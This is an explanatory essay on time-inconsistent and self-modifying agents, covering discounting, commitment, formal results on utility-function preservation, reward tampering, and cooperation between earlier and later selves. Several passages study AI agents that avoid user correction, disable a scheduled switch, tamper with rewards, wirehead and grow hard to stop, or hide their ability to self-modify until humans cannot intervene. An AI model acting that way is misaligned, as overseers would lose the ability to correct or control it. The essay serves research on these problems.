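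Finally, the agent must be able to make the change and rely on it. Miller and Yampolskiy mention that the creators of an artificial agent might have prevented it from altering its utility function. Even when the agent can make the change, it may not be worth the risk. Suppose the day-1 self in the 10-or-15 case can use a pill that works with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves its later self so confused that it gets neither reward. Its expected value is then $7.5p$, compared with 5 if it does nothing, so even a free pill is worth taking only if $p > 2/3$. If a failed pill instead left the day-2 self unchanged, a free pill would be worth taking at any chance of success.

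### Useful or required

Passing the test shows that replacement is better than doing nothing, but the agent may have an easier option. Replacement is required only if commitment (removing options) would not serve the present goal as well.

Strotz described three ways an agent can respond to a disagreement with his future self. The naive agent, whom Strotz calls a spendthrift, doesn't notice the disagreement, so he keeps making the plan that seems best today and abandoning it later for another. A second kind of agent commits himself, either by making his later choices irrevocable or by arranging a penalty for changing course. Strotz did this with his own salary, which he took in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the difference. An agent who cannot commit can still use what Strotz calls consistent planning, in which he rejects any plan he knows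 he won't carry out and chooses the best of the rest.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can do better by planning around its later self. At step 1 it gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. At step 2 it will give weights of 3 and 1 to rewards at steps 2 and 3. It can take a reward of 4 at once and nothing afterwards, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 at once and let its step-2 self choose between 3 at step 2, and 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3. The step-1 self values these two sequences, including the initial 1, at 5 and 9. The step-2 self values what remains of them at 9 and 6, so it will choose the sequence that the step-1 self values at only 5, which is less than the 8 from taking 4 at once.

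| The first self | What happens | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't foresee the change | takes 1, hoping for 9 in all, and its later self takes the 3 | 5 |
| plans around its later self | takes the 4 at once | 8 |
| binds or replaces its later self | takes 1, then 1, then 3 | 9, less the cost |

Suppose replacement reduces the first self's utility by 2, leaving it with 7. This passes the original test, since drifting would leave it with 5, but the agent should still not replace its future self because it can get 8 by planning. Replacement must be compared with the best alternative, so a planner would accept a loss of at most 1 from it. If a contract that binds the step-2 self reduces utility by 0.5, the planner would accept a loss of at most 0.5 from replacement.

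Planning around later selves doesn't always give a clear answer. One example is the earlier agent that can stop for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Lattimore and Hutter treat its selves as players in a game and look for policies that none of them would want to abandon. They find exactly two. The agent stops at the first odd-numbered step in one and at the first even-numbered step in the other. The first self would prefer the second policy, which gives it 2/3 instead of 1/2, but only if it can expect its step-2 self to follow that policy too.

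In the choice between 10 and 15, the day-1 self has no decision of its own to make, so it can't plan around what its day-2 self will do. But it could easily commit. If it signs a contract to forfeit 3 for taking the 10, its day-2 self will compare 7 with 7.5 and wait. The agent never pays the penalty, so it gets 7.5 minus at most the cost of signing. It therefore doesn't need to replace its day-2 self, though doing so might be useful.

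Strotz argued that people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose that on day 2 the agent may learn that the later reward has shrunk from 15 to 8. It could have prepared for day 2 in several ways, which compare as follows by day 1's weights.

| Arrangement made on day 1 | If the later reward is 15 | If it has shrunk to 8 |
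|---|---|---|
| none | takes the 10: 5 | takes the 10: 5 |
| irrevocable choice of day 3 | waits: 7.5 | waits: 4 |
| penalty of 3 for taking the 10 | waits: 7.5 | takes the 10 and pays: 3.5 |
| successor with day 1's weights | waits: 7.5 | takes the 10: 5 |

When the news is bad, the successor does better than either commitment because it pursues the day-1 self's goal using facts that the day-1 self didn't have. If the chance of bad news is 20%, the successor is worth 0.2 more than the irrevocable choice and 0.3 more than the penalty. The agent would replace its later self if the extra utility lost by doing so were smaller than these gains.

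A better contract could close this gap, for example by waiving the penalty whenever the later reward falls below 10. But the agent would have to think of every such case in advance and show the person enforcing the contract which case had arisen. The weakened future self that Miller and Yampolskiy describe runs into the same difficulty. Replacement is therefore most likely to be required when the later self will face many choices that nobody can list beforehand.

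An agent that can keep to a plan needs neither a contract nor a pill. This kind of commitment may be easier for machines than for people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) avoids most questions of self-control by considering an AI assistant that, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, provided the person it serves cannot switch it off. Some philosophers think rational people can do something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that an agent who did well to adopt a plan may be rationally required to carry it out, even when it would now prefer not to. If they are right, an agent needs to replace its future self less often than the table suggests, though many people reject their conclusion in cases where keeping to the plan only harms the agent.

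Strotz believed that upbringing sometimes changes the preferences themselves. He supposed that most people are born giving far too much weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. Some only learn to behave consistently, and still go on occasional binges. Others lose their original weights altogether and no longer have any use for commitment. This closely resembles replacement, except that the parents choose the new weights. A child who could choose would have no reason to want a constant rate, because it would want its later selves to keep the weights it has now.

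### The weights that get fixed depend on the day

Miller and Yampolskiy's remedy does this. Their agent at first divides a reward by one plus the delay, then changes its rule by adding the number of days since the change to that divisor. The weight on a reward at a fixed date then stays constant as the date approaches, so the new rule passes Lattimore and Hutter's test, with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1 from the day of the change.

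The remedy removes the inconsistency whenever the agent applies it, but it preserves whichever goal the agent has on that day. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and a larger one on Wednesday.

| Day of the change | Weight of Tuesday | Weight of Wednesday | It waits if Wednesday's reward is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1/3 | 1/4 | 21.3 |
| Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 24 |
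| Tuesday | 1 | 1/2 | 32 |

If the reward on Wednesday is 30, an agent that made the change on Sunday or Monday will wait for it. An agent that made the change on Tuesday will take the 16 and, judging by its new, permanent weights, will never regret it. If that agent had made the change a year earlier, it would have waited for any reward above about 16.04. These agents began with the same rule and made the same kind of change, but they now have different goals because they made it at different times.

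The altered agent also behaves very differently from the original, because keeping its ranking of dates makes it gradually lose the impatience that produced the ranking. The original always counts tomorrow half as much as today. The altered agent does so on the day of the change, but nine days later it counts tomorrow 10/11 as much as today, and it continues to grow more patient after that.

The effect is starker for the agent that halves all future rewards. If it fixes its weights on day 1, it gives day 1 a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of one half. From day 2 onwards it then values all its remaining days equally, with no present bias. If it waits until day 2 to fix its weights, it favours day 2 over the days that follow. A present-biased agent therefore has reason to remove the present bias from all its later selves while still favouring today.

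The same remedy can leave an agent with a short horizon without preferences about most of its future. Suppose the agent counts only the present step and the next, and fixes its weights at step 1. In the case where it can stop for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, this works well, because it stops at step 2 and gets 2/3. But it permanently gives every later step a weight of 0. If it exists for a thousand steps, it will have no preferences about 998 of them. The self at step 1 doesn't count this as a loss, because it never cared about those steps.

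The date on which he fixes his weights matters much less to Parfit's man, because on any date he gives 0 to every future Tuesday and 1 to all other days.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an artificial agent might put the change off. It might want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans could no longer stop it. Or it might be in a race for resources, which the expansion of the universe puts further out of reach with every nanosecond it delays. Either would be a reason not to change now. But if the agent waits, a later self will carry out the change and will want to fix its own weights. If the agent in the table puts the change off from Monday to Tuesday, it loses the 30 that its Monday self wanted. Its weights would probably change very little over a few nanoseconds, but they could change a great deal if it hid for months or years.

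The remedy also depends on a reliable count of the days since the change. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that, under relativity, less time passes for a traveller near the speed of light or near a black hole than for someone who stays at home. If an agent sent a copy of itself to another star, the copy would return having counted fewer days than the original, and the two might prefer different trade-offs even though they started with the same utility function. A later self that was only partly bound to the old plan might travel fast on purpose to change the count. The agent could avoid some of these problems by tying its weights to a single named clock, such as one left on Earth, but its travelling selves would then have to work out what that clock reads.

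## What do formal models of self-modifying agents show?

In the replacement test, the present self scores every outcome with the utility function it has now. A designer could instead have the agent score each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Let $V_t(s_t)$ be the value that the agent's utility function at time $t$ gives to the state of the world at time $t$, and let $t_0$ be the present. The agent can maximise either

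$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_0} V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_0} V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The first sum applies today's function to the whole future, and the second applies each day's function to that day.

On Monday, Parfit's man gives Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday weights of 1, 0 and 1. The first sum uses these weights, so he books the Tuesday operation. The second sum uses the weight he gives each day when it arrives, which is 1 for all three, so he books the Wednesday operation. The agent that halves all future rewards also behaves differently under the second sum. On both day 1 and day 2, it values 10 on day 2 at 10 and 15 on day 3 at 15, so it waits. If nothing the agent does can alter its later functions, the second sum uses the same list of weights every day, and by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent never disagrees with its later selves.

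This does not cure time-inconsistency if the agent can alter its later functions. Suppose the man can take a pill that makes him indifferent to all pain from Tuesday onwards. By the second sum, everything from Tuesday on then scores 0 however much he suffers, so he takes the pill. By the first sum, the pill is risky, because his Monday self minds pain on Wednesday and his Tuesday self no longer would. He would rather have the pill that removes only his concern for Tuesdays.

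### Three agents and one offer

Everitt and colleagues proved how three types of agent behave when they can choose their own next policy or utility function. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts that it will keep choosing as it does now even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it correctly predicts how its modified self will choose.

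Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that gives everything the maximum value of 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 per step by the original function. After the rewrite the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose its play then earns 0.1 per step by the original function. It can make one last good move as it issues the command.

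| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later choices to follow | Score if it stays the same | Score if it rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | each step's own function | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| ignorant | today's function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| realistic | today's function | its altered policy | 6 | 1.5 |

Keeping the current utility function is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents. The hedonistic agent expects 1 at every step after a rewrite, or 10 in total, so it rewrites. The realistic agent expects a rewrite to yield 0.6 for the last good move and 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 afterward, or 1.5 in total, so it leaves its function alone. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects 6 either way, but it gets 1.5 if it happens to type the command.

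For a hedonistic agent, choosing the utility function that gives 1 to everything, at every step, is provably always an optimal plan. No step can be worth more than 1, so no plan can score more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this plan scores exactly that. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that ignorant agents assign the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. Such an agent expects its present policy to make all later choices, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on the record of its modifications, so it predicts the same future from both plans. It might therefore damage its own circuits without expecting any loss of value.

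The theorem for realistic agents shows that if the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by that function. At each step of the proof, the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the bad choice lowers the successor's expected value below that of staying the same, so the agent rejects the successor. It may still adopt harmless changes, such as code that makes the same choices faster. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, because behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect a successor's expected value.

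Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's first utility function, so they call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. The more useful part of the theorem is that all optimal realistic agents preserve their original goal, however they break ties. The utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification for this to hold.

### The constant discount in Hibbard's proof

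In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will not change its utility function or its temporal discount. The claim about the discount seems to contradict Miller and Yampolskiy, whose time-inconsistent agent rewrites its discounting rule.

At every point in its history $h$, Hibbard's agent chooses an action and the policy it will use next. A policy $\pi$ that chooses action $a'$ and next policy $\pi'$ has the value

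$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha')$$

where the value of $\pi'$ after the action is an average over the observations that may follow. The agent's own policy, $\pi^*$, always chooses the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 says that $\pi^*$ will never replace itself, provided that $\gamma$ is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement.

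Hibbard proves this by contradiction. Suppose that at some point another policy is worth strictly more than $\pi^*$. Then after at least one possible observation, that policy must still be worth strictly more. But by definition $\pi^*$ makes the most valuable choice available at every point, so no other policy can be worth strictly more.

The argument replaces today's valuation of tomorrow's choices with tomorrow's own valuation. This works when $\gamma$ is constant because the two valuations differ only by a factor of $\gamma$, which cancels. For the agent that halves all future rewards, the valuations don't differ by a single factor. When that agent chooses between 10 on day 2 and 15 on day 3, its policy of taking the 10 is better by day 2's weights but worse by day 1's. There is therefore no contradiction, and on day 1 the agent has a strict reason to replace that policy.

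The two results differ because of the constant discount rate. Hibbard's general framework allows any discount that depends on delay, provided that its weights have a finite sum. Some of these discounts are time-inconsistent, such as present bias combined with an ordinary discount factor below 1. He assumes a constant rate only for self-modification, because his recursive formulas require it, and this excludes the agents that would want to change their discount. He probably assumed more than he needed, though. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the weights on the remaining days only need to stay in the same proportion to one another, so an agent that always gives day $s$ a weight of $1/s^2$ should also choose not to modify itself.

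Both agents score their options with their current weights. Hibbard's agent gains nothing by changing itself, because its later selves would use the same weights. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does better by replacing its later selves, which would use different weights, with a successor that keeps the current ones.

The theorem about realistic agents has the same limit, because it assumes one constant $\gamma$ and a utility function that changes only if the agent changes it. Everitt and colleagues state that they leave out changes made by anyone else, such as the agent's creator. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control of AI systems, summarises them as concluding that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. But if something else is going to change that function, evaluating futures this way gives the agent a reason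 to modify itself.

Everitt and colleagues mention an agent whose utility function is designed to change as it learns what people value. A realistic version, which foresees the change and scores the results with its utility function from before the change, has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop itself from exploring, since trying apparently inferior actions lowers its expected utility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related formal result from 2025, in which modifications that improve an agent's performance can destroy the statistical conditions it needs to learn from later feedback.

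Hibbard repeats his proposition in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and adds that an agent's definition may include changes to its utility function. The proposition doesn't cover these changes, only those that the agent chooses. The agent in his 2012 paper, for example, is defined to switch at step $M$ from a training function, which makes it learn about its environment, to a mature function.

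Whether such an agent would try to prevent the switch depends on which of the two sums it maximises. If it scores step $M+5$ with the training function, it would prefer to go on learning, so it has a reason to disable the switch. If it scores that step with the mature function from the start, the schedule is a single constant function that treats early and late steps differently, and the agent has no reason to prevent the switch. Hibbard also suggests letting the agent set $M$ according to how accurate its predictions are. The agent would then have some control over when each function applies, and it might time the switch to raise its score.

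### Changes that the agent does not choose

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the function to change for other reasons. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. A parameter $\Theta_t$ determines which reward function the agent has at step $t$, and either the agent or a user may change it, the agent by tampering and the user by updating it. A standard agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, so it scores each step with that step's function. A current-reward-function agent that decides at step $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, so it scores every step with the function it has at step $k$.

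The second formula does not specify how the agent predicts its later choices. A TI-considering agent, in Everitt and colleagues' terms (TI stands for time-inconsistency), expects its later selves to follow the utility functions they will have then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would make every later choice using its current utility function.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A TI-considering agent predicts that its corrected self would stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and the tiles and collects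 rocks. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds.

The TI-considering agent is the same as the realistic agent of 2016, and the TI-ignoring agent makes the same false prediction as the ignorant one. That prediction was a fault in 2016, because an agent that sees no harm in changing itself may do so by accident, but it is useful in 2021, because the agent also sees no harm in letting someone correct it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

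Parfit's man fits this model if the state of the world includes the day of the week. A TI-considering version of him takes the pill that makes his indifference permanent. A TI-ignoring version sees no use for the pill because he expects to go through with the Tuesday operation anyway, but he cancels it on Tuesday, like the agent Strotz called a spendthrift.

Some common learning methods may fall into these two groups without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may be TI-ignoring.

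They also show that a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. This holds if the function does not directly affect the world, reveals nothing about how the world will develop, and scores only states of the world, not later reward functions. The first condition fails if other agents can read the function, because the agent might then change its goal to convince them that it will cooperate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal definition that would cover this case. A goal encourages tampering if the agent's best action changes when it is no longer allowed to count a future with an altered goal as better than the same future with the goal preserved.

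*Universal agents and utility functions*, an online post by Heinisch, describes idealised agents with unlimited computing power whose goal appears on a screen that may show a different goal at each step. Agent 1 pursues the goal on the screen as if it would always pursue that goal. Agent 2 adds up the utility that the screen will assign at each step, which is the second of the two sums. Agent 3 judges everything by the last goal the screen will show.

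Heinisch tests these agents with an offer devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who study self-modifying agents. An agent that accepts becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action but has the highest possible utility. Agent 3 always accepts, while Agent 2 accepts only if the later gain is greater than what it loses now under its present goal. Heinisch still prefers Agent 2 because Agent 1 makes plans that it predictably won't carry out, but she invites readers to find Agent 2's flaws. One reader replied that Agent 2 would steer itself towards utility functions that are easy to satisfy.

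Another reader made up a game in which the agent sends A or B, a program changes the payoffs in a predictable way, and the agent sends A or B again.

| Payoffs | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the change | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| after the change | −1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1 sends A because it plans to send A again, but after the change it prefers B, so it ends up with AB, the worst result by its original payoffs. Agent 3 also ends up with AB, but on purpose, because it counts only the later payoffs. A reader proposed Agent 4, which scores the result by the original payoffs and foresees that its second choice will follow the later ones. It sends B first because its later self will send B either way, and by the original payoffs BB is worth 1 and AB is worth −1.

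Agent 4 is a realistic agent facing a change it didn't choose. In the game, it can only plan around its later self. If it could also stop the program from changing the payoffs, it would send A twice and get 10. By the original payoffs, this is 9 more than it gets by planning around the change, so it would accept any loss smaller than 9 to protect its utility function.

This game and the 2021 model cover predictable drift in an agent's utility function, while Hibbard's proposition and the 2016 theorems cover only changes that the agent chooses. The results are consistent because in all of them, an agent that foresees its later choices and evaluates them with its current utility function protects that function. If nothing else will change the function, the agent protects it by leaving it alone, but if something else will, the agent has to intervene.

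### Agents that make mistakes

The 2016 theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. Suppose each choice may fall short of the best one by up to $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps in which the agent could modify itself, the value it loses from then on can be as large as

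$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this grows from 0.01 at step 1 to about 0.1 at step 23, and by step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

The loss grows because the agent discounts distant harm. A loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now counts for slightly less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might accept a successor that will cause that loss. If the agent couldn't modify itself, it would still be there at step 67 to make a nearly optimal choice. Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration.

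Other kinds of error do not build up this way. Tětek and colleagues show that if the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by 0.01, it can lose about 0.2 in this example, however long it runs. The loss also stays bounded if the agent has slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong constant discount factor. These are worst cases, and the paper does not claim that every imperfect optimiser would deteriorate so badly. But an agent whose goal is stable in theory might still lose it through a series of small mistakes, even if it has no reason to change it.

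Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built agents that use their current values to evaluate changes to themselves. When an experience brings a reward the agent did not expect, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains only one on that experience. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behavior with its current estimate of reward, which stays fixed during the comparison. The agent learns from the experience only if the trained copy scores at least as well as the other.

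The experiments used four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. In this version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the intended task is still to collect diamonds. Ordinary learning agents exploited these loopholes. The agents that checked their own updates did about as well on the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

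To do this, they needed some initial exploit-free experience, so that their first estimate of reward was roughly right. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value for both copies, accepting an experience can lower true performance by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to one experience at a time, so it doesn't rule out a larger loss over many. The agent also keeps updating its estimate, so it screens later experiences using slightly different values from the ones it uses now.

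A realistic agent also has to predict what its successor will do, and theorems about computation limit how well it can do this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a program that rewrites itself without restriction will keep a behavioural property it has now after its next rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies an automatic gate that approves or rejects the replacement of one program by another. It constructs candidate programs that work against the gate, using a theorem that guarantees that there are programs whose behaviour depends on their own code. Idealised agents with unlimited computing power avoid such limits, but studying them may teach us little about real self-improvement. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025)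 notes that it isn't clear how one of the leading models of this kind would treat self-improvement.

These limits apply to procedures that must give the right answer for every possible program. An agent choosing its own successor can reject any candidate it doesn't understand, and Hibbard's agent can stay as it is. An agent whose utility function is about to drift has a harder choice, because doing nothing also leaves it with a different successor. Parfit's man needs to change only one weight, so he can easily predict the result. An agent with a more complicated utility function might have to either accept a predictable drift or make a repair without being able to check it.

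## Could earlier and later selves cooperate instead?

An agent that can't easily replace or bind its later self might still make a deal with it, as two people with different goals often do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this possibility in an online essay on decision theory and dynamic inconsistency. He imagines a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day but gets completely new ones every midnight. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as it can, and on Tuesday it tries to create joy and happiness.

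On Monday the creature would prefer to stop the change, and Christiano thinks it would probably stop it if it could. But he doesn't think the creature is irrational for pursuing joy on Tuesday, and he sees no special reason for it to go back to Monday's projects. He says it is a matter of semantics whether the creature is one agent or a new agent each day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that no large-scale concerns persist.

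### Why Tuesday need not keep a bargain

Suppose that on Monday the creature can spend an hour gathering supplies that will save its Tuesday self three hours of work. On Tuesday it can spend an hour varnishing Monday's paintings, which by Monday's goal is worth three hours of painting. If both selves did this, each would gain two hours. But the Tuesday self already has the supplies when it decides whether to varnish, so it gains two hours if it varnishes and three if it doesn't. The Monday self can foresee this, so it spends the hour painting instead of gathering supplies.

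Two people could avoid this problem by exchanging favours at the same time, or by refusing to deal again with anyone who cheated. Neither works here, because the Tuesday self can't do anything for the Monday self until Monday is over, and the Monday self can't respond to what happens on Tuesday. If the same goals came back every week, next Monday's self could punish a cheat by withholding supplies, but Christiano's creature may never want the same thing twice. A friend could hold the supplies until the varnish was dry, but that would be a commitment, which needs no cooperation from the Tuesday self.

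### Correlated choices and predicted choices

Christiano gives two reasons why the Tuesday self might cooperate anyway. It might believe that its decision is correlated with the Monday self's decision, perhaps because they reason alike. Or it might believe that the Monday self predicted its behaviour and helped only because it expected to be repaid.

How strong these reasons are depends on the Tuesday self's decision theory. A causal decision theorist judges an act only by its effects, while an evidential decision theorist chooses the act that goes with the best expected outcome, whether or not the act causes that outcome. An updateless decision theorist follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. According to the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, this last theory is meant to deal with dynamic inconsistency, another name for time-inconsistency.

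Suppose any supplies Monday's self gathered for Tuesday's self are in a cupboard that stays locked until noon. In the morning, Tuesday's self must decide whether to spend an hour gathering supplies for Wednesday's self. It thinks there is an 80% chance that Monday's self helped it if it helps Wednesday's self, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Supplies save the self that receives them three hours, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 hours if it helps and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours if it doesn't. An evidential agent helps, because it takes its own choice as evidence that Monday's self helped too. It would do so whenever the two chances differed by more than 1/3. A causal agent doesn't help, because the cupboard is already full or empty and helping takes an hour either way. Even if Tuesday's self helps, Monday's self gets nothing in return, since the help goes to Wednesday's self.

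Suppose the Monday self predicts whether the Tuesday self will varnish the paintings, is right 90% of the time, and leaves supplies only if it expects varnishing. A Tuesday self that always repays help can expect 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 hours, while one that never does can expect 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 hours. Repaying is the better policy, but once the Tuesday self has found the supplies in the cupboard, varnishing would take an hour and gain it nothing more.

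| Tuesday's decision theory | Before it knows whether Monday helped | After it has seen the help |
|---|---|---|
| causal | doesn't cooperate | doesn't cooperate |
| evidential | cooperates if the link is strong enough | doesn't cooperate |
| updateless | cooperates if the link is strong enough | still cooperates |

A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out the problem in the evidential row, and Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for updateless agents or for agents unsure whether they are real. A Tuesday self might suspect that the Monday self is only imagining it to predict what it would do. In that case, its choice would help cause the real Monday self's decision, so even a causal agent could have a reason to repay if it cared about joy in the real world.

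Cooperation is also worth less to the Monday self than replacement. If the Tuesday self kept Monday's goal, it might spend eight hours on art, whereas the exchange gives the Monday self a net gain of two. The Monday self would therefore choose replacement unless it used up at least six more hours than the exchange. Christiano likewise says that correlation is a reason to be kind to the next self when stopping the change takes a lot of resources. And if the Tuesday self would be a causal decision theorist, the Monday self would have to make it updateless before they could cooperate. The Tuesday self would keep its own goal, but the Monday self would still be altering it to serve Monday's goal.

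### When the bell rings

Christiano thinks most people are inconsistent in the same way as his creature, though they don't notice it. Suppose that at 7 a.m. he believes there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. He doesn't mind whether the version of himself who hears the bell or the version who hears silence stubs his toe. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the version who heard silence.

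This looks like ordinary learning, since he always cared about himself and has now found out which world is real. Christiano tests that explanation by changing the case. At 7 a.m. someone duplicates him and sends the copies to two cities, and a bell will ring in only one of them. Both copies are real, and each cares equally about both copies until it learns which city it is in. The copy that hears the bell starts to care far more about itself than about the other.

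Christiano argues that before the duplication, Paul knew everything relevant and cared about both copies. He doubts there was any further fact about which copy would be "him". He is answering the objection that each copy cared about itself all along and was only unsure which copy it was. One could say that Paul's preferences stayed fixed on "the real me" while the meaning of that phrase changed, but Christiano thinks this amounts to the same thing as a change in preferences.

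Here the changing weights apply to people instead of days. Before the duplication, Paul gives each copy a weight of 1, but if a copy that hears the bell cares only about itself, it gives itself a weight of 1 and the other copy 0. Suppose each copy can stub its own toe once to spare the other three stubbed toes. The earlier Paul wants both to do it, which would leave each with one stubbed toe. After the bell, neither copy has a selfish reason to do it, so each ends up with three. Evidential copies could still cooperate if each took its own sacrifice as evidence that the other would do the same.

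Christiano doesn't claim that every rational mind would change in this way, and his own concern for others doesn't change. If he wanted money only to improve the world, then both before and after the bell he would give up $1 so that his copy could have $2, because he wouldn't care which of them spent it.

### The transparent boxes

He applies the same analysis to a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the player's choice. The player faces two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000. The big one holds $10,000 if a very accurate predictor expects her to leave the small box whatever she sees in the big one, and is empty otherwise. If she sees the big box is empty, she can have $1,000 or $0, so causal and evidential decision theorists both take the small box. Beforehand, she would have much preferred to be someone who never takes it.

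Christiano argues that the player's situation has the same structure as the creature's at midnight. Before she looks, she cares about the versions of herself who might see a full box and those who might see an empty one, in proportion to their probability. When she sees that the box is empty, she stops caring about the versions who see a full one. He notes one difference, which is that new information causes her change rather than the passage of time, so she could avoid it by closing her eyes.

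The comparison works best if the predictor runs detailed simulations of the player. There are then three copies of her, two simulated and one real, and they can disagree just as the copies in the two cities do. If the predictor only studied her past behaviour, the player who sees a full box may be only a possibility, so it is more natural to say that she has learned something and still wants what she always wanted. Christiano accepts that people differ on whether they care about worlds that might have been real. A commenter also noticed that the world contains more beauty if the Tuesday creature looks after Monday's paintings, but a player who leaves the $1,000 doesn't improve the life of anyone who saw a full box. She only makes it more likely that such a person exists.

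*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a similar claim about the usual version of the puzzle, that people should take both boxes at the moment of choice but commit to taking one if they can decide in advance. A causal decision theorist can reply that the player's preferences don't change. She always wants more money and commits herself only to influence the predictor, whereas Odysseus had himself tied up because he expected to want something different later.

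### Freezing the later self's values

A commenter asked whether someone about to be duplicated should alter his brain so that both copies keep caring about each other. Christiano replied that he would want to keep caring about his copies, but that it isn't clear he should modify himself to keep his preferences from changing unless doing so takes very little effort or sacrifice. He mentioned that an agent's decisions are related in complicated ways to those of its past and future copies. For example, an agent that keeps its own values from changing may have to treat that as evidence that its predecessors tried to do the same.

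He thought the case for modification was much stronger when chance decides the new values. Suppose an agent now cares equally about A and B, but after a coin toss it will care about only one of them. It will then choose either 10 units of the one it cares about and none of the other, or 6 units of the one it cares about and 9 of the other. With its new values, it will take the 10. The present self, giving A and B half weight each, scores that option at 5 and the alternative at 7.5, so it would give up as much as 2.5 to keep its mixed values. Someone who cared only about A would agree before the toss, because the change yields an average of 5 units of A, while keeping the mixed values yields an average of 7.5.

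Another commenter replied that future selves might make these mutually beneficial trades without being modified, if they were evidential decision theorists and similar enough to one another. This would be enough for copies in two cities, but after an ordinary coin toss only one of the selves exists, so it would also have to care about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The commenter thought that most of the benefit from freezing values came from letting the present self influence which later selves come to exist, and make those with good opportunities to help do so without getting anything back. Some of the later selves would predictably be worse off as a result.

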